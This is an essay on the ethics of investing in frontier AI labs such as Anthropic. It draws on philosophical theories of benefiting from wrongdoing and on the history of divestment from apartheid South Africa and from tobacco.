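Tallinn turned down a board seat because he thought the conflict of interest would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. A director owes loyalty to the company and would find it awkward to call for a halt to its research. Refusing the seat protected his freedom to speak, but it also removed the most direct way to influence the lab, and influence was half of his reason for investing.

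His shares also create a conflict of interest. If a new law cut Anthropic's value by 10%, an $18 billion stake would lose $1.8 billion. Critics worry that investors in this position will go quiet about the company's faults or find reasons to oppose regulation. They also mention pressure from friends and colleagues at the lab, which can influence even someone who would never knowingly put money first.

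Tallinn has continued to speak out as an investor. He has called frontier experiments reckless and asked governments to limit the computing power that labs may use for training. His example shows that an owner can remain a critic, but it does not show that most will. Speaking out is easier for him because he was rich before Anthropic existed and does not run a company. An investor who has most of their savings in a single lab, or who hopes for a place in its next funding round, has more to fear from criticizing the labs.

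Tallinn's proposals may also hurt his finances less than they seem to. If labs stopped training while their current models stayed in use, Anthropic could keep selling Claude, and no newcomer could build something better. As Dina notes, some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Nothing suggests that this is Tallinn's motive, since he was warning about AI long before he had a lead to protect. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a call for a pause is sincere or motivated by profit, and his shares give opponents a reason to discount what he says.

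### After a change of mind

Suppose you lend your car to a neighbour who seems sober, and then learn that he is drunk and already driving. You did nothing wrong in lending it, but you have more reason than a stranger to ring him or call the police. Investors who reasonably backed a lab and later come to think it is too dangerous are in a similar position. If backing it was unreasonable, they owe more, because they also have a wrong to put right.

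Investors who have concluded that their influence on a lab does not work should start by refusing to give the lab more money, because that influence can no longer justify joining the next round.

They should also speak publicly. An investor cannot get back money that the lab has spent, but can withdraw an endorsement. If Tallinn's reputation helped Anthropic recruit, he would undo a little of that help by saying clearly that the company should stop training new models, and he might even keep some people from joining. Speaking only to the founders in private would leave his endorsement in place. Tallinn himself has complained about people in the industry who worry in private but publicly avoid any step that would address the problem.

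Voting gives investors less influence, because Anthropic's co-founders can outvote all the others combined on matters put to all shareholders. A dissenting vote can still embarrass the managers or encourage other shareholders to ask questions, but that is a weak reason to keep $18 billion of shares.

The other argument for keeping his shares is Tallinn's original one, that a buyer would probably care less about extinction than he does. This would matter if he could use the shares to change what Anthropic does, but he says he can change very little. A buyer who cared less would therefore do little additional harm.

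Selling his stake would free him from the conflict of interest, though it would take no money back from Anthropic. He could then call for strict regulation without anyone wondering how it would affect his fortune. He could also use the proceeds to make amends, for example by funding safety research that no lab controls.

He might prefer to wait so that he has more to give away later. But he would then be hoping for a higher share price, which depends largely on Anthropic continuing the training he wants it to stop.

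## Giving away the profits

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also early backers of Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did this to avoid profiting personally from selling the shares on the public market. Levine declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). By the time Anthropic went public, the stake was worth billions of dollars.

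Moskovitz, who had attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer, said in November 2026 that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. His defence of the original investment is much like Tallinn's, but the transfer raises a separate question. If Anthropic wrongs people by endangering them, do its investors owe those people any of their profits, and does giving the profits away settle the debt?

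Most venture funds kept their gains, including Menlo and Lightspeed with their $25 billion stakes. Matt Murphy of Menlo said more than five of the firm's own investors had each received more than $1 billion in returns, Dina reports.

### Gaining from somebody else's wrong

Some philosophers think that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong merely because they gained from it. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, imagines a woman who leaves £1,000 for a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the instructions, and the gardener cuts the hedge of the man next door instead. The man had been planning to pay £1,000 for the same peacock, but forgot to post the letter. He has done nothing wrong, but Butt thinks he should give her the £1,000. Butt admits that audiences split sharply over the case.

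Butt's reason is that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong and then refuse to undo it when undoing it would leave you no worse off than if it had never happened. Beneficiaries owe the victim enough to make up the loss, but no more than they gained from the wrong. They have to pay only when the wrongdoer can't. The duty is stronger if the wrongdoer acted to benefit them, as when the man's own mother swapped the instructions. Companies try to enrich their shareholders, so on this view shareholders have a stronger duty than people who gain from a company's conduct by accident.

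In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough by itself to make someone owe its victims. In one case, a terrorist's bomb drives two strangers into the same café, where they meet and later start a very profitable business. They gained from the bombing, but it would be strange to say they owe the injured a share of the profits. However, someone who innocently accepts a stolen car as a gift has to return it to its owner.

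Barry and Wiens explain the difference by asking whether keeping the gain sustains a wrongful harm. It does if the beneficiary holds something the victim still has a claim to, such as the car, or if the gain came through a practice that violates other people's claims. Suppose a law firm unfairly holds back its female lawyers. The men it promotes owe the women something, even though no particular woman had a right to any particular job. They can compensate the women or work to change the firm's practices. Once the firm has reformed and fully compensated the women, the men owe them nothing more on this ground, although they are still better off because of the discrimination.

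Repayment is simpler when we know who the victims are. The sale of FTX's Anthropic stake helped repay FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025), and nobody had to decide whether humanity in general had a claim to the money.

### Choosing to profit

The man came home to find the peacock already finished, whereas investors choose to buy their shares. The philosopher Avia Pasternak thinks that because people who benefit voluntarily chose to take the gain, they have weightier duties to the victims than people who cannot avoid benefiting. A partner at Menlo benefits voluntarily, while a student whose scholarship comes from an endowment that invested with Menlo cannot avoid benefiting.

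This distinction weakens Butt's limit on what beneficiaries owe. It would be unfair for the man with the peacock to lose money because of somebody else's crime, since he never asked to be involved. An investor who sought the profit has less right to that protection.

Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, argue that some people who cannot avoid benefiting from a wrong still do wrong themselves, by intending to benefit and acting on that intention. For example, suppose a baker learns that a gang will burn down the only other bakery in town, and he can't get the police to believe him. He will gain customers whatever he does. But if he borrows money to expand because he is counting on the fire, he has made the crime part of his business plan. He can then hardly refuse to share his gains with the other baker by claiming to be an innocent bystander.

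Most investors in AI labs count on capable models rather than on danger, and would be just as happy if those models were perfectly safe. An investor who picks a lab expecting it to beat its rivals by skipping safety tests is more like the baker.

Anyone who bought new shares helped pay for the lab's work as well as benefiting from it. Barry and Wiens discuss only beneficiaries who contributed nothing to the wrong, so their theory, like Butt's, sets at most a minimum for what venture funds owe. If innocent people sometimes have to give up their gains, people who financed the wrong presumably owe at least as much, and they may owe something even if they gained nothing. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt in 2024, its backers would have had no profits to give away, but they would still have helped fund whatever danger it had created by then.

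### Sandbu's objection

In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) denies that profit makes investors responsible for what a company does. Many people trade shares with other investors, so their gain depends on the change in price and the company may never pay them anything. For example, someone might buy shares in a burglar after a police crackdown, expecting the police to lose interest, and sell them before the burglar pays out any loot.

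One could reply that the price of the shares still depends on how much the burglar steals. Sandbu answers that this reasoning would make far too many people responsible. A trader who sells insurance against a company's default gains when the company does well, without lending it any money. If shareholders differ from the trader because they have a legal claim on the company, then that claim makes them responsible, whether or not they profit.

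Sandbu accepts that the argument from profit is easier to make when one person finances another directly, as when you pay for a burglar's crowbar in return for the loot. Venture funds that bought new shares in a young lab were much closer to this case than ordinary share traders are. But even in this case, profit doesn't seem to be what makes the financier complicit, since you would still have paid for the crowbar if the police caught the burglar empty-handed.

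Profit can still affect what a complicit person owes. Suppose two getaway drivers do the same job in a robbery. One receives £50,000, and the gang cheats the other out of his share. They are equally complicit, but the first should give back the £50,000.

Christopher Kutz made a related point in response to an earlier version of Sandbu's paper. Climate change is mostly a side effect of legitimate business, so Kutz thought the question was who should bear the cost of changing course, not whom to blame. Asking someone to bear a cost takes much less justification than blaming them. Sandbu replied that some companies do commit outright wrongs for which people deserve blame, and that Kutz had changed the subject from what investors ought to do to what governments may make them do. His first reply is fair, but the second is less convincing, because investors can ask what share of the cost they ought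 to bear before any government imposes one, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their gains without being forced.

### Repaying people for a risk

The victims, if there are any, are all the people the lab has endangered without their consent. If the risk is of a global catastrophe, that means everyone. On Oberdiek's view, the lab can wrong them even if no disaster follows. Barry and Wiens can allow for this because they count violating someone's rights as a wrongful harm even if it leaves the person no worse off.

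Their first test still doesn't fit, because the people in danger never had a claim to Anthropic's shares the way an owner has a claim to a stolen car. Their second test fits better. Perhaps everyone has a claim that labs not gamble with their lives, and investors profit from a practice that violates it. But that violation continues as long as the labs keep gambling, whoever owns the shares. By this standard, an investor doesn't resolve anything by giving every share to a museum, but may do so by helping to bring in rules that make the labs safer.

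Butt's theory has a different difficulty, because it requires beneficiaries to make up the victim's loss, and people who never suffer a disaster may have lost nothing. But Butt also speaks of lessening the effects of a wrong, and reducing the danger would do that. He would make the wrongdoer pay before innocent beneficiaries do, and Anthropic can afford a lot of safety work, having received more than $90 billion from its flotation. Its financiers can't use this rule to avoid paying if they are complicit themselves.

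Sending the money directly to the people in danger would be almost pointless. If Menlo divided $25 billion equally among 8 billion people, each would get about $3:

$25,000,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ $3

Few people would accept $3 for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. American regulators deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost value each death it prevents at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is worth $10,000:

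0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

For 8 billion people the total is $80 trillion, more than fifty times Anthropic's value at its IPO price. The size of the risk is invented, and using an American figure for the whole world is questionable. But even if the risk were a hundred times smaller, fair compensation would be $800 billion, over half of that value. Investors therefore cannot compensate people for a risk of this size out of their profits, though they could use those profits to help reduce it.

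Donating the profits to safety work that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits everyone in danger, including people who have never heard of the lab. Similarly, *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* notes that many people argue that wealth from the activities that caused climate change should cover much of the cost of responding to it. The safety work should be independent of the labs, because paying for a lab's own safety team may free its other money for building more capable models.

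**Insurance.** Investors could pay into a reserve for the survivors of a disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, though this wouldn't help if the disaster killed everyone. The reserve would have to hold assets other than shares in AI labs, since those shares would probably crash just when survivors needed the money.

Robert Goodin has argued that people who cannot return gains from wrongdoing to the victims should still give them up, by paying them into a general public fund. This avoids the hopeless task of working out each person's share. But an American fund would leave out most of the people a lab endangers. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, Goodin and Barry also consider using public money to top up what beneficiaries give back. That works badly for a global risk, because the taxpayers who supplied the extra money would also be victims.

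### Anthropic's own fund

A month before going public, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI makes less secure.

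Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that its employees pledge to donate. Together with the fund, these commitments cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

At the IPO price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion. But Anthropic presents the fund as a way to pursue its mission, and the fund would be poor compensation for danger. Anthropic would own it outright, so the company that critics accuse of endangering people would decide what those people receive. Its announcement also rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. That limits a very rich company's influence on politics, but it also prevents the fund from paying people to lobby for stricter rules on AI labs.

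The fund also does best when the lab grows quickly. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the fund starts with $50 billion of shares. If the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the extra 2%, the fund will hold 7%, or $105 billion. Its holdings would more than double while the company's value grew by half. Charities hoping for grants from the fund would have a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, even if they were worried about its direction.

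Other shareholders may pay for part of this. If Anthropic creates new shares for the fund and the fund gives them away, everybody else will own a smaller part of the company. A firm with a $25 billion stake would lose about 5% of it, or $1.25 billion. An investor who voted for the plan could take some credit for that, but the loss would be a small part of the firm's profit, and helping displaced workers does little for people in danger of being killed.

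### What Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer settled

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up far more than 5%. They also did it before most of the gain existed, since Anthropic's valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and the flotation. If investors' only duty is to avoid keeping the profits of a wrong for themselves, the couple have met it.

They have repaid the people Anthropic endangers only if the nonprofit uses the money to help those people, for example by funding independent safety research rather than an opera house. Because Levine would not name the nonprofit, outsiders can't check how it spends the money or whether it still owns the shares. If it still owns them, its budget depends on Anthropic's success, much as the budget of Anthropic's own fund would.

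The couple might well have given the money away in any case. According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), they had donated more than $4 billion by November 2025 and aim to give away as much as they can as quickly as they can. Whether a gift like this repays a debt depends on whether the people in danger get something they would not otherwise have had. If you owe a neighbour £1,000, your usual donation to a hospital doesn't settle the debt, but paying the neighbour does, even if you were going to give the money away and will hardly miss it.

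Moskovitz and Tuna have a good record of funding AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that their foundation supported work on it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the New York Times calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to it. If their Anthropic money adds to that work, it is about as good a repayment as an investor can make for contributing to a risk. Moskovitz's public call for a slowdown also counts in his favor, because on Barry and Wiens's view people can meet their obligations partly by trying to change the practice they profited from.

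Menlo's partners could do something similar, but they can't give away the whole $25 billion, because most of it belongs to their clients. Venture partners usually keep about a fifth of the profit. At that rate, if Menlo paid less than $2.5 billion for its stake, the partners' share at the IPO price would be more than $4.5 billion. They could give that away without breaking a promise to anyone. The clients would have to decide what to do with their own gains, and a foundation that spends its returns on malaria nets has a better reason to keep them than a billionaire who spends them on a yacht.

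Giving away the profits does not change how much blame an investor deserves for the original purchase. If it was reckless to back Anthropic in 2021, it was reckless whatever the investor did with the money in 2025, just as a thief who returns a wallet has still stolen it. If backing Anthropic was justified, the investor had no blame to remove. The transfer does support Moskovitz's claim about why the couple invested, since people who wanted to get rich would not normally give away a stake in such a fast-growing company. But this evidence is limited, because people's aims can change in four years and Moskovitz was already a billionaire.

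An investor who promises from the start to give away any profit invests with a slightly different purpose from an ordinary investor's, and so may deserve less blame. But they still help to pay for the danger, and they need the lab to succeed for their charity to get anything. Feeling generous might even lead them to take a bigger gamble with other people's lives than they would for their own benefit.

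## Apartheid divestment and the wish for clean hands

An investor who gives away every dollar of profit has still helped to pay for a lab. The only sure way to avoid that is to refuse the shares, even if somebody else buys them and the lab gets the same amount of money. Many opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white rule, likewise wanted churches and universities to sell their shares in companies that operated there, whether or not selling would change anything.

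### The campaign

In November 1962 the United Nations General Assembly called for sanctions on South Africa, but the resolution was not binding and the country's main trading partners opposed it. American churches and students targeted banks and companies instead. In the late 1960s they pressed New York banks to stop lending to the South African government, and some churches closed their accounts. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors' shareholders to vote for the company to withdraw from South Africa. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who had just become the company's first black director, spoke in favour, but the proposal lost heavily.

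Sullivan then tried to improve the companies that stayed. Under the Sullivan Principles, which he launched in 1977, companies promised to desegregate their canteens and workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train black workers and promote them to management, and help with housing and schools. In 1984 he added a duty to oppose the apartheid laws themselves. More than a hundred American companies signed up.

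The principles let university trustees take a middle course by keeping shares in companies that had signed and selling the rest. Critics objected that a company could treat its own staff well and still pay taxes and sell equipment to the government. In 1987 Sullivan himself gave up on the principles and called on American companies to leave South Africa.

In 1977 Hampshire College in Massachusetts sold its shares in companies operating in South Africa, but most institutions that divested did so in the mid-1980s, after protests spread across American campuses. Students at Dartmouth College built a shanty town on the college green in November 1985. Columbia University had already decided that autumn to sell its shares, and in 1986 the University of California decided to sell holdings of about $3 billion. By 1988 roughly 150 American colleges and universities had divested fully or in part. Congress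 imposed sanctions in October 1986 over President Reagan's veto, and General Motors and IBM announced later that month that they would pull out of South Africa. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s.

### Whether selling worked

The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and C. Paul Wazzan looked for an effect of divestment on South Africa's financial market and on the share prices of American companies with operations there. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, they found no discernible effect on share prices and suggested that the shares had mostly passed from socially responsible investors to more indifferent ones. Howe, a Harvard student, had predicted this in *Bogus Assumption* in 1984. He agreed that apartheid was despotic and that Harvard ought to press companies for change, but expected that anyone who bought the shares Harvard sold would care only about profit.

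Supporters of the campaign reply that they never meant to lower share prices. *Why fossil fuel divestment is so important for UCT and South Africa* quotes a writer who published a 700-page history of the campaign. He or she calls the lack of any effect on prices "totally irrelevant" and thinks the campaign worked by other means. Davis, in *Response to Why Divestment Fails*, says sanctions cost South Africa only about 0.5% of its national income. But he also describes a 1989 survey he co-directed, which found that white South Africans were more resigned to giving way on apartheid when they felt at risk of becoming pariahs.

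This survey is better evidence that isolation worked than that selling shares did. White South Africans also faced sporting boycotts, trade sanctions and foreign banks that refused to renew their loans. In 1985, a large university could reasonably hope that a public sale would add to the pressure, but someone who quietly sold ten shares could not. Anyone who thinks that person should have sold anyway needs a reason other than the sale's effects.

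### Moral taint

*Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement* (Manulak 2024) describes how activists sometimes appealed to disgust and presented apartheid as a disease that the world had to isolate. The underlying idea, which philosophers call moral taint, is that a connection with wrongdoing can stain people who are not at fault and have had no effect on it.

Appiah's *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991) examined this idea in connection with divestment. Gregory Mellema drew on it to argue that a wrong can damage the moral standing of someone who is not responsible for it. Marina Oshana thinks people can even be tainted by bad luck, for example through their family history. A man who learns that his grandfather ran a slave-labour camp has done nothing wrong, but it would be odd if the discovery meant no more to him than to a stranger. Oshana thinks he should feel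 shame and try to atone. A shareholder has less excuse than the grandson, because she chose her connection to the wrong.

But a feeling of contamination is a poor guide to what is wrong. Many white South Africans felt it at the thought of sharing a swimming pool with black people. To trust the feeling, we need an independent reason to think the connection matters.

Taint also seems to pass to whoever buys the shares. In 1987 the philosopher Steven Cahn posed a puzzle for people who think it immoral to own shares in companies that invest in South Africa. They can sell only if somebody buys, and the buyer then owns what they consider immoral to own. If it is wrong to entangle someone else in immorality, selling is wrong too. Saul Smilansky thinks the seller acts in bad faith because she offers as acceptable something she believes is tainted. To avoid this, she would have to take the shares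 off the market. Cahn had already objected that destroying shares makes matters worse for the remaining owners, since each then owns a bigger part of the company.

In *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, Gordon and Sadowsky (1989) reject several attempts to solve the puzzle. One compares selling shares to resigning from an immoral job. They reply that an employer independently decides to hire a replacement, whereas a seller directly involves the buyer. This contrast is weak on a stock exchange, where buyers decide to buy without knowing who is selling and could easily get the same shares from someone else. Gordon and Sadowsky also suggest that an owner might be able to renounce the shares without selling them.

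The puzzle does not affect people who refuse to buy the shares, since they have nothing to pass on. But even for them, taint alone is a weak reason to refuse. If owning the shares would be wrong because the shareholder helps the company or lets it act for her, we can object to that without appealing to taint. If she does neither, taint may explain why she would feel uneasy about owning the shares, but not why she must refuse them.

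### Keeping one's own agency out of it

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of somebody who refuses for the sake of integrity. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as a mere means of producing good results and ignores that he would be doing the work himself. Tallinn's hope of displacing careless investors resembles the argument for George to take the job.

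George would develop the weapons himself, while a small shareholder only owns shares. *The Ethics of Shareholding* (Langtry 2002) explains how her agency might still be involved. If Alice tells an agent to buy her a luxury car and he chooses a Jaguar, he buys it on her behalf, although she never asked for a Jaguar. Langtry argues that directors are similarly agents of every shareholder, because their authority comes from the shareholders together, so they set the company's broad course on each shareholder's behalf. By not owning the shares, a small investor can keep the company's misconduct from being done on her behalf, even though she usually cannot stop it.

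Langtry argues that a shareholder who objects would not do enough by writing to the directors, because they would still act for her as long as she owned the shares. He concludes that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently misbehaves unless you are able and willing to stop it. He allows exceptions, for example when refusing would require a great sacrifice.

Most people who buy shares never think about authorising anybody, but Langtry replies that people who sign a contract can be bound by clauses they have not considered. His reply is fair for a company like General Motors, whose shareholders elected its directors. Like Sandbu's similar view, it works less well for Anthropic, whose outside investors have little say in choosing the directors.

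Integrity can also be too strict a standard, because almost everyone has some connection to the labs. In the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?*, a small investor describes selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The investor did not expect this to slow AI down, but did not want "to invest in the end of humanity". Someone replied that buying a computer probably helps Nvidia more than owning its shares does.

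Another participant made a deliberately crude estimate of how much it would hurt Microsoft if someone sold $300,000 of its shares. Suppose the sale lowers the share price by one cent for a month, and each cent raises the interest rate on Microsoft's $60 billion of debt by 0.0001 percentage points. The extra interest is then:

$60,000,000,000 × 0.000001 / 12 = $5,000

If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes to AI, the sale cuts its AI budget by about $500. Even that estimate may be too high, since Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued and a lower share price makes buybacks cheaper.

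These replies show that the investor had little effect, which the investor had already accepted. They do raise a question of consistency, since someone who sells Nvidia shares and then buys its chips still supports the company. But an investor doesn't have to cut every connection to a company before cutting one. Shares are also easier to give up than computers, and shareholders gain directly from the companies' growth.

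Concern for one's own integrity doesn't justify a choice that would harm other people too much. Williams himself imagined a traveller who can save nineteen captives only by killing a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. He thought the traveller should probably do it. If keeping some shares would prevent a catastrophe, a wish not to be involved would be a poor reason to sell them.

### Protest as a way to dissociate oneself

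A refusal can also show what someone thinks of a wrong. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, asks why anyone should protest an injustice they have no reasonable hope of ending. Some people admire such protest, while others suspect that the protester only wants to be, or appear, morally "pure". One defence is that protesters dissociate themselves from the wrong, which can be worthwhile even if the wrongdoers take no notice.

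*Desert and Dissociation* compares distancing yourself from a wrongdoer to thanking somebody. If a stranger pulls your child out of a river, you thank him because of what he did, even though your thanks can't make the rescue more successful. Similarly, keeping your distance from a wrongdoer recognises how serious the wrong is. Someone who carries on as if nothing had happened treats the wrong as unimportant, which helps explain why failing to dissociate can make a person complicit.

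A sale serves this purpose only if other people can understand what it means. A fund that sold its General Motors shares in 1985 because it expected car sales to fall made the same trade as a university that sold them in protest. A university's decision to sell was well suited to this purpose because its trustees voted, gave their reasons and made the news.

The message is also unconvincing if the seller's other conduct contradicts it. A university that sold its shares in a computer company but invited the company to recruit on campus would look as if it was mainly trying to quiet its students. A university that wants to protest could also issue a statement. Selling can make the statement more credible, but only if the university gives something up, and it gives up very little if it can buy other shares that are just as profitable.

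### Whether refusing is self-indulgent

Critics say that people who refuse to be involved protect their self-image while others suffer the consequences. If an American company closed its factory in South Africa, black workers might lose their wages, while a divesting trustee in Massachusetts would lose nothing. Helen Suzman, who had fought apartheid in parliament for decades, opposed sanctions because she thought they would do more harm than good.

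Selling shares in a company is different from closing its factories. If selling shares had no effect on the companies, no workers lost their jobs because of it, so critics cannot object both that the sales were useless and that they hurt black South Africans. But supporters who say the sales helped drive companies out have to accept some responsibility for the jobs lost when those companies left.

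Gordon and Sadowsky ask why somebody who sells shares for moral reasons should count as self-righteous, when he may simply be trying to avoid acting immorally. Williams gives a fuller answer by distinguishing a person who refuses because of what is being done to others from one who refuses because he likes to think of himself as someone who would refuse. Only the second is self-indulgent, and generous people can have the same fault. A woman may visit her sick father because he is lonely or because she enjoys being a devoted daughter, but the possibility of the second motive is no objection to visiting the sick.

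Even an investor who refuses with good motives should consider whom the refusal will hurt. The anti-apartheid campaigners' best answer was that they were doing what many of the victims had asked for. The African National Congress, the main liberation movement, had called for boycotts, divestment and sanctions. It did not speak for every black South African, and surveys of black opinion in the 1980s gave conflicting results. But a trustee who acted on the ANC's call was listening to people who had far more at stake than his reputation.

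### Refusing Anthropic's shares

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He said in 2025 that he declined "to avoid contributing to x-risk", meaning the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. He did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid being personally involved in work he thought increased the danger, and to keep his judgement of the company unbiased.

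These reasons combine integrity, expression and a practical concern about conflicts of interest. The worry about signalling is also partly about results, because an endorsement from people who feared AI could help Anthropic recruit. Tallinn, who did invest, says the same worry made him hesitate. But he thinks Anthropic could easily have raised the money from others, and it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

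Tallinn also offered a defence of Dai's choice, which was that perhaps people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who thinks like them, since many such refusals might matter even if one does not. Dai was not persuaded, because he thinks people differ too much in their values and beliefs for one person's choice to settle what others do. He relies mostly on ordinary moral judgement instead.

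One person who disagreed with Dai warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to keep their hands clean. Someone else asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, which on a hypothetical stake of $100,000 would have given him $35 million to donate. Dai said he had no regrets, partly because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he can be confident won't do more harm than good.

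Dai's answer is reasonable for grants to AI safety groups, whose strategies he often distrusts, but less convincing for charity in general. If it costs about $5,000 to save a life by handing out mosquito nets, $35 million would save about 7,000 people, which is a lot to give up for clean hands. But nobody could have counted on such a return in 2021, when most young companies were likely to fail. We should judge Dai by the much smaller gain he could reasonably have expected, and by that standard his refusal does not look self-indulgent.

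### Refusing in private

Dai does not seem to have mentioned his refusal publicly until 2023. His impression of Amodei's views on safety came from a private document, and he thought discussing it openly would be bad manners. For about two years, hardly anybody outside Anthropic would have known that he had declined.

A private refusal can preserve someone's integrity completely, since George keeps out of weapons research whether or not he tells his neighbours. But it is not much of a protest, just as a letter of thanks left in a drawer does not thank anybody. Anthropic's founders could learn something from Dai's private refusal if he gave them his reasons, but the engineers who were deciding whether to work there could not.

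Dai, however, wanted only to avoid giving an endorsement he didn't believe in, and silence is enough for that. If you refuse to write a job reference for someone you have doubts about, no employer will hire him on your recommendation, even if you never explain your refusal.

But when investors refuse silently, a lab can seem to have broader support among people worried about AI than it really has. A recruit in 2021 could read that Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but not that others with similar fears had turned it down. An investor who wants to counteract this has to refuse publicly.

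### When people dispute the wrong

The students and trustees who argued about divestment in the 1980s mostly agreed that apartheid was wrong and disagreed about what to do. Even Howe, who opposed selling, called apartheid disgraceful. A university that sold its shares therefore did not have to explain what it was condemning, and no trustee who sold after months of student protests would have had to prove that the reason wasn't financial. Informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic wrongs anyone, so a refusal to buy its shares is harder to interpret. One reader asked Dai for earlier evidence that he had declined because of the danger and not because he expected a poor return.

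The dispute also weakens the argument from taint. If Anthropic does nothing wrong, owning its shares cannot taint the owner, however uneasy they feel. A public refusal meant to condemn the lab could also be unfair to its staff, many of whom joined because they thought they could make AI safer.

Declining to vouch for a lab requires much less certainty than condemning it. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that Anthropic is acting recklessly has good reason not to endorse it, but not enough to call it reckless. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* reports a related exchange about Bostrom's proposal to open investment in AI labs to people around the world. Dai objected that this would reward early investors for increasing the danger, and Bostrom replied that moral praise and condemnation were better tools than punishing people financially for acting on existing incentives.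 People who praise or condemn still have to get the facts right. A university that sold its Anthropic shares today and announced that the company was endangering humanity would need to show why, which no university had to do for apartheid.

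## Divesting from tobacco and fossil fuels

Campaigners against tobacco and fossil fuels had a harder case to make than opponents of apartheid did, because both industries were lawful and huge numbers of people chose to buy their products. In that respect, the two industries are much more like AI labs than apartheid was.

### Harvard's cigarette shares

In 1988 a Harvard advisory committee pointed out that the university already refused to own shares in some companies to avoid being associated with gambling or prostitution. The committee's memo, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Tobacco Divestment Weighed*, suggested treating cigarettes the same way. Harvard's treasurer, Roderick MacDougall, was doubtful and asked how anyone could influence tobacco companies by selling their stock (Yoo, 1988, *Harvard Mulls Tobacco Divestment Because of Sales in Third World*).

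Before deciding to sell its tobacco shares in September 1989, Harvard wrote to the companies to ask about their responsibilities when selling cigarettes in developing countries, and what they told smokers in places with few health regulations. Some did not supply the information. Others had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code, or disputed that tobacco causes disease. Harvard University's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (2024) gives two reasons for the decision: the university did not think it could change the companies' marketing by remaining a shareholder, and it did not want to be associated with products that create "a substantial and unjustified risk of harm to human health".

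This was a reasonable answer to MacDougall, because Harvard had tried and failed to influence the companies, and its second reason did not depend on influence. The university finished selling in March 1990, and its president disclosed the sale in May in a letter to three students. Also in May, the trustees of the City University of New York voted 9 to 2 to sell about $3.5 million of tobacco shares from a $60 million portfolio, according to Lewin (1990), in *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco*. A vice-president of Philip Morris said that shareholders could use any criteria they liked.

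### Did the smokers consent?

Cigarettes harm people who use them as their makers intend. Investors who want a tobacco company to sell more cigarettes therefore want something that causes disease, even if they regret the disease.

Smokers' choice to take the risk would be a good defence for the investor if all smokers were adults who knew the danger and could easily stop. Somebody who sells ropes to mountaineers, for example, does not wrong them when one falls. But nicotine is addictive and many smokers start young. A survey reported alongside Lewin's article found that nearly a fifth of American high-school seniors smoked every day. The companies had also spent decades telling their customers that the danger was unproven, so they cannot say that those customers accepted the risk.

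### Manufactured doubt

By 1950 studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American tobacco companies responded with an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, in which they said there was no proof that cigarettes caused the disease and promised to pay for research. For decades the industry funded and publicised work that made the link look uncertain. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

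An investor who believed the advertisement in 1954 had some excuse, since the companies were misleading their shareholders as well as their customers. But the excuse was weak, because most of the reassurance came from the accused companies, which had an interest in denying the charge.

By 1964 at the latest, investors in tobacco companies could no longer plead ignorance of the harm. That year a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Anyone managing a university's money could have read its report. Harvard, which has a school of public health, kept its tobacco shares for another 25 years.

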